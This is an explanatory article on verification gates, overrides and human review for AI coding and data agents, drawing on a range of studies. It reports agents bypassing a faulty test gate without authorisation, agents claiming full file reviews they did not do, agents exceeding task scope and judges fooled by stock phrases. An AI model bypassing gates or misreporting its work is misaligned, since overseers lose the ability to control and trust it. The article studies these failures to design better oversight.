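Moreira fixed the analysis plan in advance and ran twelve small software projects, each with 8 to 12 modules, under one unchanged version of the tools. Each project took 1.1 to 5.3 hours, including pauses. Moreira discarded seven other projects, mostly because a repair to the tools during the trial had changed their version. Two of the seven failed because an instruction with no mechanism to enforce it had not changed the agents' behaviour.

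Each of the 19 lenses found at least one fault that no other lens found, and the average overlap between lenses was 11%. This supports keeping all of them, at least for the one model used.

IACDM's witness criterion for the testing phase depends on a separate program that records successful test runs. In four of the twelve projects, the program recorded no success even though the tests were passing, so the gate refused finished work. This evidence about gates was a by-product, and with so few projects, the underlying rate of such refusals could plausibly be anywhere between 10% and 65%.

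Moreira identified three causes. The recorder looked for certain phrases in the summary that a test program prints, but one test program ordered the words differently. In another case, a duplicated setting suppressed the summary. Elsewhere the summary was readable but the recorder never ran, and Moreira could not establish why.

Two design errors made these faults worse. The recorder relied on printed text instead of the exit code, the number a program returns to signal success or failure. It also did not distinguish a failed test run from one it could not observe, so a recorded failure stayed in place after a later run that it could not read. An agent could repair its code, pass the tests and still face the same refusal.

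In all four projects, the agent got the gate to accept genuine output from a real test run, and told the operator without being asked. Moreira found no falsified result. These were still bypasses under the definition above, because nobody had authorised them. The recorder did not establish where a result came from, so it would also have accepted a false one, and the projects' safety depended on the agents being honest.

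The trial's official records included 390 entries explaining how the work had met its exit criteria, with an average length of 791 characters. In the four affected projects, the entry for the tests stated the correct result but did not mention that the recorder had failed. An auditor who read only these entries would have concluded that the gate had worked in all twelve projects. Moreira learned of the failures from the agents' running logs.

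### Why false refusals produce stuck agents

Moreira concludes that making a gate harder to fool, without also fixing its false refusals, "produces stuck agents rather than honest ones". When a gate wrongly refuses finished work, the agent has no fault to repair. It can use up its retries, change work that was already right, or look for a way around the gate.

Moreira considers the workarounds a rational response to a gate that offered no legitimate way forward. That is a fair criticism of the gate, but an operator was present in these projects, and the agents could have stopped and asked. Nobody has tested whether agents would do so if the gate explicitly offered that option.

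Retrying may not help, because a verifier can make the same mistake every time. In *Recoverability and Verifier Strength* (Wang and Qi, 2026), a language model judged 80 attempts by a customer-service agent, four at each of 20 airline tasks. It rejected 8 of the 38 successful attempts, or 21%. All eight came from two tasks, so it must have rejected all four attempts at each. An agent behind that gate could do the work correctly four times and still reach its retry limit.

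Moreira therefore argues that a gate has a second duty besides refusing, which is to report what it observed. Without this, nobody can tell a justified refusal from a malfunction. The hospital's data gate should be able to produce at least three different reports:

- The check found 900 patients in both sets. The agent should repair the data.
- The check has not run on these files. The controller should run it, without counting a failed attempt.
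- The check ran, but the controller cannot read its result. Someone should repair the verifier while the data wait.

If a gate reported only "refused", the agent would go back to its data in every case. Bhardwaj and colleagues partly solve this with a separate verdict for when the verifier could not assess the work, but the gate's report also needs to include the observation itself. Similarly, when Wang and Qi's platform cannot approve a change without a person, it records which condition is missing so that someone can see what is waiting and why.

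Moreira drew up fourteen corrections to the tools after the trial. Six concern the test recorder, and Moreira insists on making those six together. If developers only made the record harder to forge, the next agent with passing tests and a broken recorder would be stuck.

### Agents that exceed their authority

The agents in Moreira's trial disclosed what they had done, but owners can't rely on agents to do so. In Smyth and colleagues' file reviews, agents often claimed to have done a full review when they had missed files. Agents can also exceed their authorisation, as Reuters reported of GPT-6.1 Astra, whose release OpenAI shelved after internal tests.

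When users review an agent's actions poorly, the agent can damage their files. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents mishandling files. Weak review by the user contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the approval request did not make clear what the command would do to the files. Some reports had both problems. The reports cover only failures, so they can't show how often agents mishandle files, but they do show that a permission request is of little use if the user can't understand it.

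Permission to use a tool is also different from permission to do a particular thing with it. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make these decisions, points out that an agent can respect every permission boundary and still exceed the scope of its task. After one practitioner refused several requests, the agent carried on with another approach, and the practitioner could not tell whether it was still respecting the limit.

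A phase gate can help if its exit criteria include scope. In *Verification Gates*, a lesson from an online course on building agents, the gate compares the files the agent changed with a list agreed beforehand. A change to a forbidden file blocks the work, while a change to an unlisted file may block it or produce a warning. The hospital could allow the agent to write only the two datasets and the list of exclusions during data preparation. This check comes too late to prevent the damage, so the hospital would still need to limit the agent's access.

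### What makes an override sound?

Suppose a patient withdraws consent after the hospital group has approved the plan. The agent rightly moves the patient's two admissions to the list of exclusions. But the plan has no rule about withdrawn consent, and the gate rejects any exclusion that does not follow a rule. The verifier has applied the criterion correctly, but because the criterion is incomplete, a person should be able to let the work through.

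A sound override has four parts.

| Part | What the hospital would record | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| A named person | The project's statistician, identified by a personal login | Nobody answers for the decision, or the agent makes it |
| A reason | The patient withdrew consent on a stated date | A reviewer cannot judge whether the exception was right |
| A limited scope | These two admissions, this criterion and this version of the data | The exception covers later work that nobody has examined |
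| A later review | A colleague checks the exclusion before the report goes out | A bad exception becomes a habit |

*Verification Gates* describes software that enforces most of this. Only a person can override a blocking fault, and the log must record the time, the fault, the reason, the person's signature and the exact version of the code for each override. The controller rejects an override without a signature.

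An exception record can have all the right fields and still be weak evidence that the person named in it made the decision. *gsd-verifier*, a set of written instructions for a checking agent, also calls for the requirement, the reason, the name of the person who accepted the exception and the time. But the checking agent itself writes the report that contains this entry. Its instructions tell it to look for a matching entry but include no step to confirm who made it.

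Its rule on scope is also loose, because an override applies to a requirement if about 80% of the words match. "No admission appears in both sets" and "No patient appears in both sets" share five of their six words, or 83%. By a plain count of words, an override of the first requirement would also waive the second, the one that protects the hospital's comparison. Matching overrides to requirements by exact identifier would avoid this.

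Permission for a whole class of actions carries a similar risk. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) compares people who wrote rules for an agent in advance with people who decided on requests as they arose. In an initial sample of 94 participants, the rules blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than case-by-case decisions did (95% confidence interval 9.8 to 40.2). Only 16 participants in that sample wrote rules, and the task was to approve single actions rather than whole phases. Still, the result supports using overrides that cover one case and then expire.

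Someone other than the person who grants an override should know about it. NASA's senior managers did not know about Mulloy's waivers of the shuttle's launch constraint. The hospital's controller could send every override to the project's owners automatically. It should also keep a copy of the data from before the exception. Wang and Qi found that restoring a saved copy of an agent's instructions brought back its earlier behaviour, whereas attempts to reconstruct the old version did not. However, restoring a copy cannot undo decisions the hospital has already made with the data.

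### Should a gate allow overrides at all?

StateGate has no override in its main procedure, and in Huang and colleagues' design the run ends when the retries are used up. *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* brings in a person at that point, and the course lesson lets a person override any blocking fault.

Wang and Qi's platform takes a position in between. It rejects a change that its verifier rates as worse than the existing version. If the platform cannot safely decide by itself, for example because nobody has measured the verifier's reliability, it holds the change for a person to decide. People therefore decide cases where evidence is missing rather than overrule clear results.

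The case for forbidding overrides is that people grant them under pressure. A deadline is a poor reason to accept a contaminated dataset, and a manager who can't make exceptions can't be pressured into making one. Without overrides, a pass also always means that the work met its criteria, so whoever runs the later phases doesn't have to check whether somebody waived them.

But under a ban on overrides, owners who lose an expensive run to a false refusal may loosen the criterion or switch off the gate, which affects every later project. An override records a single exception and leaves the criterion unchanged, so it is the smaller intervention when the case is unusual. If the same exception keeps coming up, the owners should correct the criterion.

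The hospital could sensibly allow overrides for some criteria but not others. A comparison is unfair if the same patients appear in both sets, whatever the reason, so that criterion should have no override, and the agent should repair the data. If the criterion's verifier malfunctions, someone should fix it and run it again. The rule on exclusions could allow an override because the people who wrote the plan could not foresee every case.

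### Approval fatigue

The value of a human override depends on how carefully the person reviews each request. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of the coding agent's permission requests. That figure alone is weak evidence of inattention, because most requests are probably harmless.

A test with dangerous commands is more informative. According to Hyrax's blog post on Anthropic's results, human testers stopped only 143 of 1,053 such commands (13.6%). They stopped about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic classifier stopped 89%. Anthropic published the results to support making automatic review the default, so it had an interest in the outcome. The 89% figure also doesn't show how many safe commands the classifier blocks.

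Hyrax also reports that users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes. People seem to read plans more carefully than repeated requests to run commands, though they may also reject a sound plan because they have changed their minds. If attention explains the difference, that is a reason to ask people for a few substantial decisions at phase gates rather than send them constant requests during the work.

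Code review shows a similar drift over months. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code changes written by AI agents, covering 11,429 reviews. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's record to 36.8% in the second half. The number of comments on specific lines fell by 22% from the earliest tenth of reviews to the latest tenth.

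The agents' code may have improved over the same period, which would justify more approvals, but Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of its quality. However, the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut their comments most, which looks more like declining effort. Approval rates for code written by people fell in the same repositories, so the reviewers had not become more lenient about everything.

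Asking people to review more can even make a system less safe. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models a reviewer who catches every dangerous action until a limit of C reviews, and then becomes less reliable with each further one. After ℓ reviews, the chance of catching a dangerous action is

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

With C = 25, this chance falls to its minimum of 20% by the 65th review. Turan applied the model to 125 proposed actions, most of them deliberately hard to classify. When the reviewer saw every action, 57% of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 42% when an automatic filter sent the reviewer only the riskiest 64% of actions. The simulation illustrates the argument but does not test it, because Turan assumed the fatigue rather than measuring it.

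### What an override rate can reveal

The share of refusals that people override is a useful warning sign, but to interpret it, the owners need to know how often the gate is wrong. In the earlier example, 70% of datasets are good, and the verifier passes 95% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones. Out of 1,000 datasets, it refuses 35 good ones and 270 bad ones. A perfect reviewer would override 35 of the 305 refusals, or about 11%. If people overrode 150, at least 115 of those overrides would have let defective data through.

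A high override rate can also mean that the gate has become worse. If a change in the hospital's file format made the verifier refuse good datasets, frequent overrides would be the right response until someone fixed the verifier. The two explanations call for opposite remedies, so someone who did not grant the overrides should examine a random sample of the refused work to find out which one applies.

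An override rate near zero may mean that every refusal was justified, or that the override procedure is so slow that people have found another way around the gate. The owners should therefore compare the log with the phases that actually started, and treat any phase that started without a logged pass or override as a bypass.

The time people spend on each decision can also indicate how much attention they are paying. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) lists two signs of weakening attention: reviews get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, and reviews take no longer when the work is more complex. Total waiting time can be a misleading measure. In Yu and colleagues' data, the median delay before a review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, probably because the changes spent longer in a queue, while comments declined.

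Yu and colleagues recommend rotating reviewers and having a second person inspect long runs of approvals. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* adds that organisations should drop targets that reward reviewers for volume. At the hospital, the statistician who grants overrides should not have a bonus that depends on finishing the project by the end of the month.

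## How much does a weak verifier let through?

When the hospital's statistician overrides a refusal, the controller's log records who did it and why, but a false pass looks the same in the log as a correct one. The owners can therefore find out how much bad work gets through only by testing the verifier on work whose quality they already know.

### Five gates in a row

Suppose each of the hospital project's five phases has a 20% chance of producing a serious defect. Without gates, the project ends clean with probability 0.8⁵, or 33%. Now suppose that a gate follows each phase and misses a share m of the defects, and that the agent repairs every defect the gate catches. The project then ends clean with probability

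(1 − 0.2m)⁵

| Gates | Chance that a phase leaves a defect behind | Chance that the project ends clean |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 33% |
| Miss half of the defects | 10% | 59% |
| Miss a tenth of the defects | 2% | 90% |

This calculation treats the phases as independent and equally risky. If one misunderstanding caused most of the defects, they would tend to cluster in the same projects, and more projects would finish without any. The calculation also assumes that no later gate catches what an earlier one missed, and that false refusals do no harm.

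The assumption that the agent repairs every caught defect is probably the weakest. Dastidar (2026), in *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?*, gives a formula without it. If a phase's work is sound with probability p, checking changes this to

p(1 − fb) + (1 − p)cr

Here c is the share of defects that the verifier catches, and r is the share of caught defects that the agent repairs. f is the share of sound work that the verifier wrongly flags, and b is the share of wrongly flagged work that the attempted repair damages.

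Dastidar measured some of these rates in his own company's product, an AI business analyst. On 400 spreadsheet tasks, the check caught about 20% of the failures, or about eight. The agent repaired six of them, so the repair rate of about 75% is very uncertain. No false alarm damaged a correct result.

If the agent can repair 75% of the defects that gates catch, gates that catch 90% of defects would leave 71% of hospital projects clean, compared with 90% if it could repair every caught defect. If the controller stops any project with a caught defect that the agent can't repair, 21% of projects would stop and 8% would finish with a hidden defect. At the same repair rate, gates that catch only 20% of defects would leave 39% of projects clean. If their false alarms also led the agent to damage 5% of its sound work, 31% would be clean, slightly fewer than with no gates.

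### Verifier strength

Wang and Qi define verifier strength as the Matthews correlation between a verifier's verdicts and those of a trusted reference verifier. For work that the reference has already sorted into good and bad, it is

σ = (good passed × bad refused − good refused × bad passed) / √(all passed × all refused × all good × all bad)

A value of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the verdicts carry no information about quality, and −1 means they are always wrong. If a verifier always gives the same answer, the formula divides zero by zero, and the score is 0 by convention.

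Accuracy, the share of verdicts that are right, can make such a verifier look good. The table compares the verifier from the earlier examples, which passes 95% of good datasets and 10% of bad ones, with one that passes everything.

| Share of datasets that are good | Verifier | Accuracy | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | Earlier example | 93.5% | 0.85 |
| 70% | Passes everything | 70% | 0 |
| 95% | Earlier example | 94.75% | 0.64 |
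| 95% | Passes everything | 95% | 0 |

When 95% of the datasets are good, the useless verifier is slightly more accurate than the useful one. Strength also depends on how common bad work is. The useful verifier's error rates are the same in both cases in the table, but its strength falls from 0.85 to 0.64 when bad work is rarer. A strength measured with one agent may therefore not apply when a better agent takes over.

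Wang and Qi's model judge for airline tasks had a strength of 0.70, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.36 to 1.00, so the judge could be anything from poor to perfect. It passed 4 of the 42 failed attempts, or about 10%, but all four were attempts at the same task. Allowing for this, Wang and Qi put the upper limit for its false-pass rate near 37%, rather than the 20% they would get by counting each attempt separately. In the five-phase example, a false-pass rate of 10% leaves 90% of projects clean, and a rate of 37% leaves 68%.

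Narrowing that range requires many examples of failed work. To show that a verifier passes at most 5% of bad work, the owners would need about 59 separate tasks that the agent had failed, and the verifier would have to reject the work on all of them. The failures should also come from the agent that the gate will check. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) singles out the rate at which a verifier accepts the worker's actual errors, which may differ from its rate on planted errors.

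Two verifiers of similar strength can differ in which mistake they make more often. Another of Wang and Qi's verifiers, which compared the agent's actions with a reference list, had a strength of 0.67. It passed 21% of failed attempts and refused 12% of successful ones, roughly the reverse of the judge's rates. At that false-pass rate, 81% of five-phase projects would end clean, compared with 90% for the judge. The difference between the two verifiers was not statistically significant, as there were only 20 tasks. Wang and Qi still recommend a separate limit on false passes where they are especially harmful, which seems right for a phase gate.

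Published error rates vary just as much. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of verifiers used in training, cites a model judge with 33.6% false passes and 16.2% false refusals on a set of mathematics problems. On other test sets, a specialised model passed only 2.0% of wrong answers but refused 39.2% of correct ones.

All these figures depend on the reference being right. *Veritas* (2026) describes a system that writes verifiers automatically and compares them with the official tests on the Terminal-Bench command-line problems. The generated verifiers erred mainly by rejecting correct solutions, while the official tests more often accepted wrong ones. A strict verifier scored against such tests would be penalized for correctly rejecting solutions that the tests accept.

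### Do weaker verifiers choose worse work?

Wang and Qi tested this by having verifiers choose among eight versions of an agent's instructions. They created verifiers of known strength by reversing a random share of the reference's verdicts, then compared each verifier's choice with the one the uncorrupted reference would have made.

As strength fell from 1 to about 0, the chosen version's success rate on new tasks dropped by an average of 6.7 percentage points, but the trend was not statistically significant (fitted slope −0.065, 95% confidence interval −0.234 to 0.120). A second set of tasks, from retail, showed no trend.

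The experiment had little chance of finding an effect. It used 20 test tasks, and Wang and Qi estimate that it needed about 220. The eight versions were also so similar that a random choice would lose only 6.9 points on average.

A weak verifier may do more harm at a phase gate than this experiment suggests. Wang and Qi's verifiers judged each version on 60 runs, so random mistakes largely cancelled out, and at a verifier strength of 0.60 the loss was only 0.3 points. The hospital's data gate would judge only one dataset, so a single mistake would decide the outcome.

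### Gates that have stopped discriminating

A gate can keep returning plausible scores even when they no longer depend on the work being checked. On Wang and Qi's platform, a model judge scores a set of training examples for variety before anyone trains a model on it. The judge's instructions are to reward sets drawn from many source tasks and penalise sets dominated by one.

Wang and Qi varied the share of examples that came from the largest task across four levels and ran each setting ten times. In 9 of 37 configurations, the judge gave the same score at every level. In the production set-up with three source tasks, it returned 0.250 in all 40 runs, with no error message, whether the largest task supplied a third of the examples or 83%. With six source tasks, the same judge's average score fell from 0.94 to 0.37 as the largest task's share grew, so testing only that set-up would not have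 revealed the problem.

All nine failures involved the smallest of the three judge models tested. That model also ran 33 of the 37 configurations, so the count alone is weak evidence, but both larger models responded to dominance when given the same inputs. Wang and Qi compare the constant score to a strength of zero, which is a little too harsh because the judge still applied one of its two criteria, giving higher scores to sets with more source tasks.

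Wang and Qi propose two tests for this kind of failure. In one, called "delete the signal", the gate's owners copy a real input, remove all information about the property the gate should judge, and run both versions several times. If the scores are the same, the gate's scores don't depend on the property. Suppose a model judge at the hospital has to decide whether the two datasets share patients. If it still finds no overlap when the patient numbers are missing, it can't have been comparing them. Wang and Qi's own test took 40 calls to the model, and they advise repeating it whenever the model, prompt or request format changes.

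The other test, "check the guarantees", covers the technical settings the gate relies on, such as a fixed format for the verdict. For each setting, the owners send an input that would produce a different answer if the system ignored the setting. Three settings failed on Wang and Qi's platform. The most dangerous failure was in their company's gateway to the model, which silently dropped the required output format from requests.

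A gate can pass the deletion test and still be wrong, because the test shows only that the score changes. The gate's owners also need to try it on samples they know to be good or bad. Wang and Qi repaired their gate by telling the judge to give a score of at most 0.10 if one task supplies more than half of the examples. The judge followed this rule in all 30 comparison runs, whereas the original wording had never produced a score that low. But the input already stated the largest task's share as a number, so a short program could have applied the rule without a model.

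The tests should cover the whole route from the work to the controller's verdict. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied their company's agent for ordering food and drink. The judging model noted a suspected bug in 125 of 220 test conversations, but the gate failed none of them. The gate's verdict did not depend on the judge's scores, which a test of the judge alone would not have shown. The gate could fail a conversation only if the agent crashed, did not respond or broke one of a few fixed rules.

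The work being judged can also cause a judge to pass it wrongly. According to *Checking the Checkers*, a single symbol or a stock opening phrase raised the average false-pass rate to 80.6% for Llama-3-70B, an older open model, but only to 6.0% for OpenAI's o1.

Other gates refuse everything, which also gives them a strength of zero. *VerifierBench* (2026) tested programs that language models had written to check agents' work. In one batch of 222, between 68 and 75 refused every sample, depending on the test condition. These programs accounted for about 95% of all false refusals. Testing a gate on one correct sample is enough to reveal this fault.

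A gate that passes everything can let an agent undo its own progress. In *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026), a gate that relied on the agent's self-evaluation accepted the results of all six work cycles. The measured output peaked at an average of 95.0 and then fell to 76.7 because later changes damaged earlier gains. The decline occurred in all three repetitions.

### StateAct's finish gate

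Even a gate that checks the work and ignores the agent's claims can be weak. *StateAct* (Yang, Jian and colleagues, 2026) describes a Salesforce system for long desktop tasks, such as editing spreadsheets and importing calendars. When the agent reports that it has finished, a separate model instance examines the computer. This instance receives the original instructions but not the agent's plan, messages or reasons for thinking the work is complete. It can read files and databases, and it must find the required result itself. If this instance rejects the work, the agent gets a description of the fault and tries again, for up to three rounds.

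Yang and colleagues ran the system on the 108 tasks of OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark that gives partial credit for incomplete work. These were the gate's final verdicts:

| | Fully correct | Imperfect |
|---|---|---|
| Passed | 28 | 68 |
| Refused | 1 | 8 |
| Never reached the gate | 0 | 3 |

The gate therefore passed 68 of the 76 imperfect tasks that reached it, or 89%, so its strength is about 0.11. In the five-phase example, gates with this false-pass rate would raise the share of clean projects only from 33% to 37%. However, some of the imperfect tasks may have had faults too small to count as serious defects.

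The gate was best at finding missing or misplaced results. In one task, the agent had to import 14 events into a calendar. A complete copy was in the downloads folder, but the calendar contained only eight events, so the gate rejected the work. It sometimes caught wrong values too. When it recalculated the status of 40 sales contacts from the source records, it found that the agent had used an outdated record for one of them, and the agent corrected the error.

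Most of the faults the gate missed concerned the content of the result. Yang and colleagues examined all 79 imperfect tasks and attributed 38 to faulty reasoning, such as a wrong value or a misread instruction. The gate often read the same source in the same way as the agent and reached the same wrong answer. Hiding the agent's account from the gate does not solve this problem. In another 14 tasks, the gate passed structural faults that it could have caught. Another 22 involved ambiguous instructions or material that the model could not handle, such as audio and video. Yang and colleagues did not explain the remaining five.

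The final verdicts make the gate look less useful than it was, because they leave out faults the agent repaired after the gate refused its work. The gate sent 28 tasks back at least once, and six of them ended up fully correct. When Yang and colleagues removed the gate, the share of fully correct tasks fell from 26.9% to 23.1%, and the average partial score fell from 61.6% to 57.5%.

That is encouraging but weak evidence. The first difference amounts to four tasks out of 108. If the two rates came from independent samples, the standard error of their difference would be about six percentage points, which is larger than the 3.8 points observed. Yang and colleagues report no repeated runs or confidence intervals for this comparison. The gate also gave the agent more time to work, so some of the gain may have come from the extra attempts.

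### What do retries do?

StateAct's gate sent back 28 tasks, and 22 of them were still imperfect at the end. At most eight of those 22 ended with a refusal, so the gate let through at least 14 imperfect tasks that it had already refused once.

Suppose a verifier passes 10% of defective work, and an agent that cannot do the task submits four defective attempts. If the verdicts are independent, the chance that at least one attempt passes is

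1 − 0.9⁴ = 34%

The risk is much smaller if the agent usually does good work, because a good attempt will probably pass before a bad one does. The next table assumes that the verifier also passes 95% of good work, that the attempts are independent, and that the controller stops the project after four refusals.

| Share of attempts that are defective | Defective work passes at the first attempt | Defective work passes within four attempts | Good work passes within four attempts | Project stops |
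|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.0% | 2.6% | 97.2% | 0.2% |
| 80% | 8.0% | 21.2% | 50.4% | 28.4% |
| 100% | 10.0% | 34.4% | 0% | 65.6% |

Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, derive the share of accepted work that is wrong. If an attempt is good and passes with probability x, and is defective and passes with probability y, that share is

q = y / (x + y)

The number of attempts does not appear in the formula, so in the middle row about 30% of accepted work is defective whether the gate allows one attempt or four. With more attempts, fewer projects stop and the gate accepts more work, both good and bad. *Odds Law* (2026) expresses the same limit as odds. A pass from this verifier multiplies the odds that the work is good by 95/10, or 9.5, however the agent produced it.

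The 90% in the first table was calculated for perfect repairs. If every repair is instead a new attempt with its own 20% risk, the formula gives a q of 2.6% for each phase, and 88% of the projects that finish are clean.

In practice, the owners don't know which row of the table applies, but repeated refusals suggest that a phase is hard for the agent. Suppose half of all phases are easy, with 20% of attempts defective, and half are hard, with 80% defective. Then 9.5% of the work that passes at the first attempt is defective, compared with 28% of the work that passes at the fourth, because most phases that reach a fourth attempt are hard. It would be sensible to have a person examine any work that passes after several refusals.

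### Why clustered errors change the figure

The 34% figure assumes that the verifier's mistakes are spread evenly over defective work. Wang and Qi's judge made very uneven mistakes, passing all four failed attempts at one task and rejecting all failed attempts at other tasks. With such a verifier, submitting the same defect four times is no more likely to get it passed than submitting it once. If the verifier always passes one defect in ten and never passes the rest, the chance of a false pass is still 10% after four tries.

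Clustering has the opposite effect if the owners check one piece of work several times and require every check to pass. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes repeated independent checks of one answer, which can make a verifier more reliable, from submitting different answers, which is a form of search. Four independent checks, each with a 10% false-pass rate, would all pass a defect once in 10,000 cases. If the same defects fool every check, the rate stays at 10%.

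Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, offers a model for the cases in between. Each defect has its own probability of passing, and the correlation between two verdicts on the same defect measures how much the mistakes cluster. Applied to the 10% verifier, the model gives these results:

| | Independent mistakes | Correlation of 0.3 | Complete clustering |
|---|---|---|---|
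| Four attempts with the same defect, any of which may pass | 34% | 24% | 10% |
| One attempt and four checks, all of which must pass | 0.01% | 1.2% | 10% |

Repeating the same kind of check becomes less useful because the first checks catch the easy defects. The defects that survive several checks are mostly ones the verifier tends to miss, so another check catches few of them.

The first row applies only if the agent keeps making the same mistake. If each attempt contains a new, unrelated defect, the chance returns to 34% even when the verifier's errors are clustered. It could be higher if the agent learns from each refusal how to satisfy the verifier without fixing the work.

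Model judges probably fall between the two extremes. In *From Prose to Properties* (2026), a model judge examined 504 packets of research evidence five times each and gave the same verdict all five times for 396 of them. It found 342 of the 553 planted faults, while a program given the same evidence found all of them.

Han shows that two verdicts on each defective item are enough to estimate the correlation. Suppose the hospital runs a model judge twice on 100 defective datasets that its agent has produced. If the judge passes ten each time, and five of them are the same, the correlation is

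(0.05 − 0.10²) / (0.10 × 0.90) = 0.44

Han has tested the method only on simulated data. Two verdicts also aren't enough to tell whether some defects always pass or just pass very often, which determines how much repeating the check many times could help. The program that compares patient numbers needs no estimate, because it is deterministic and running it again on an unchanged dataset gives the same result.

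## What if the verifier makes the same mistakes as the agent?

Suppose the hospital's plan says only "divide the records at random". The agent takes a record to mean an admission, so some patients end up in both sets. A verifier that reads the plan the same way will pass the data on every attempt. Such a verifier may still be right most of the time, so its overall accuracy is weak evidence of whether it makes mistakes on the same cases as the agent.

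### The chance that both are wrong

Let a be the share of phases in which the agent makes a serious error, and b the share in which the verifier gives the wrong verdict. If the errors are independent, both happen together with probability ab. If they are not, the result depends on their correlation r, which for two events of this kind is

r = (P(both err) − ab) / √(a(1 − a)b(1 − b))

The top line is the excess over chance. The bottom line is the product of the two standard deviations, which keeps r between −1 and 1. Rearranging gives

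P(both err) = ab + r√(a(1 − a)b(1 − b))

Defective work passes the gate when the agent and the verifier both err, and the verifier refuses good work when only it errs. The next table uses a 20% error rate for each, with the earlier assumptions that the agent repairs every defect the gate catches and that false refusals do no harm.

| Correlation | Both err | Defective work that passes | Good work refused | Five phases end clean |
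|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 20% | 20% | 82% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 60% | 10% | 53% |
| 1 | 20% | 100% | 0% | 33% |

The verifier is 80% accurate in every row, so its accuracy doesn't show whether it makes the same mistakes as the agent. In the last row it passes everything, so it is wrong exactly when the agent is. A high correlation between their errors can come from leniency as well as from a shared misunderstanding.

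A more accurate verifier lets less defective work through, even when its mistakes overlap with the agent's. For example, an agent might make mistakes in 20% of phases, and a verifier might give the wrong verdict in 5%. The verifier would then pass 5% of the defective work if its errors were independent of the agent's, and 25% in the worst case, where all its errors fall on defective work.

Negatively correlated errors would be even better than independent ones. If the agent and the verifier each err 20% of the time, a correlation of −0.25 would mean that they never err together. That would require a verifier that is reliable exactly where the agent is weak.

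### Why extra reviewers add little

Owners may hope to solve the problem by adding reviewers. Suppose n reviewers score the same work, and we rescale their errors so that each has a variance of 1. If every pair of errors has correlation r, the variance of the average error is (1 + (n − 1)r)/n. For independent reviewers it would be 1/n. The group therefore averages out its errors as well as this number of independent reviewers would:

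n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

If the correlation between reviewers' errors, r, is 0.5, three reviewers are equivalent to 1.5 independent ones, and nine are equivalent to 1.8. Adding more reviewers can never bring the equivalent to 2, because the limit is 1/r.

*How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) explains that the formula describes the averaging of standardised errors, and applies directly to raw errors only if they have equal variances. It does not give the accuracy of a majority vote or the chance that every reviewer misses the same defect. That chance is what matters at a gate where a single refusal blocks the work.

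*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how much the errors of nine models from seven developers overlapped. The models judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. An answer counted as right if it matched the majority view of 100 people. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model and about 94% in a simulation with independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors had been independent.

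Some of these apparent errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences. But even on the items where at least 80% of the people agreed, the nine models were worth only 2.67 judges. Changing the prompt made almost no difference, but asking the models to reason step by step reduced the number to 1.94.

A panel of judges can be useful even when its members make many of the same mistakes. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used models to check product labels for online shops, found that 21 judge configurations were equivalent to about 2.6 independent ones, yet the panel outperformed every individual judge. Errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families, so adding a judge from a new family helped more than adding a new prompt for a model already on the panel.

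Owners who measure the correlation between repeated verdicts should do so separately for good and defective work. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) warns that pooling the two makes an accurate model's verdicts look highly correlated merely because the model accepts good work and rejects defective work.

### Knight and Leveson's experiment

Software engineers argued about the same problem in human programmers forty years ago. In N-version programming, several people or teams write the same program separately, all the versions run on the same input, and a vote decides the answer. If the versions fail independently, two out of three will rarely fail together. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether they do fail independently.

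Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program from one specification, without communicating with each other. The program had to decide from a set of radar points whether to launch an interceptor missile. According to the summary in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026), each version first had to pass 200 random tests. All the versions then ran on a million random inputs, and a version failed on an input if any of its 241 output bits differed from a reference program's.

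Knight and Leveson used each version's failure rate to calculate how often two or more versions would fail on the same input by chance. The actual frequency was so much higher that they rejected the hypothesis that the versions failed independently, at the 99% confidence level. *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990) nevertheless describes the individual programs as "extremely reliable".

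Programs written independently can still fail on the same inputs, because some inputs are harder than others for every programmer. Suppose two programs each fail on 1% of inputs. If all inputs are equally hard and the programs fail independently, both fail on 0.01% of them. If all the failures occur in the hardest tenth of inputs, where each program independently fails 10% of the time, both fail on 0.1 × 0.1² = 0.1% of all inputs, which is ten times as often. The same applies to an agent and a verifier that both make more mistakes on a particular kind of data.

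Supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson responded that some of these critics had made inaccurate statements about the work. The original conclusion was cautious and applied to "the particular problem that was programmed for this experiment", as quoted by the engineer Jack Ganssle. It rejected the assumption that versions fail independently, a weaker claim than saying several versions are no better than one. Later work by Les Hatton found that using several versions could still improve reliability.

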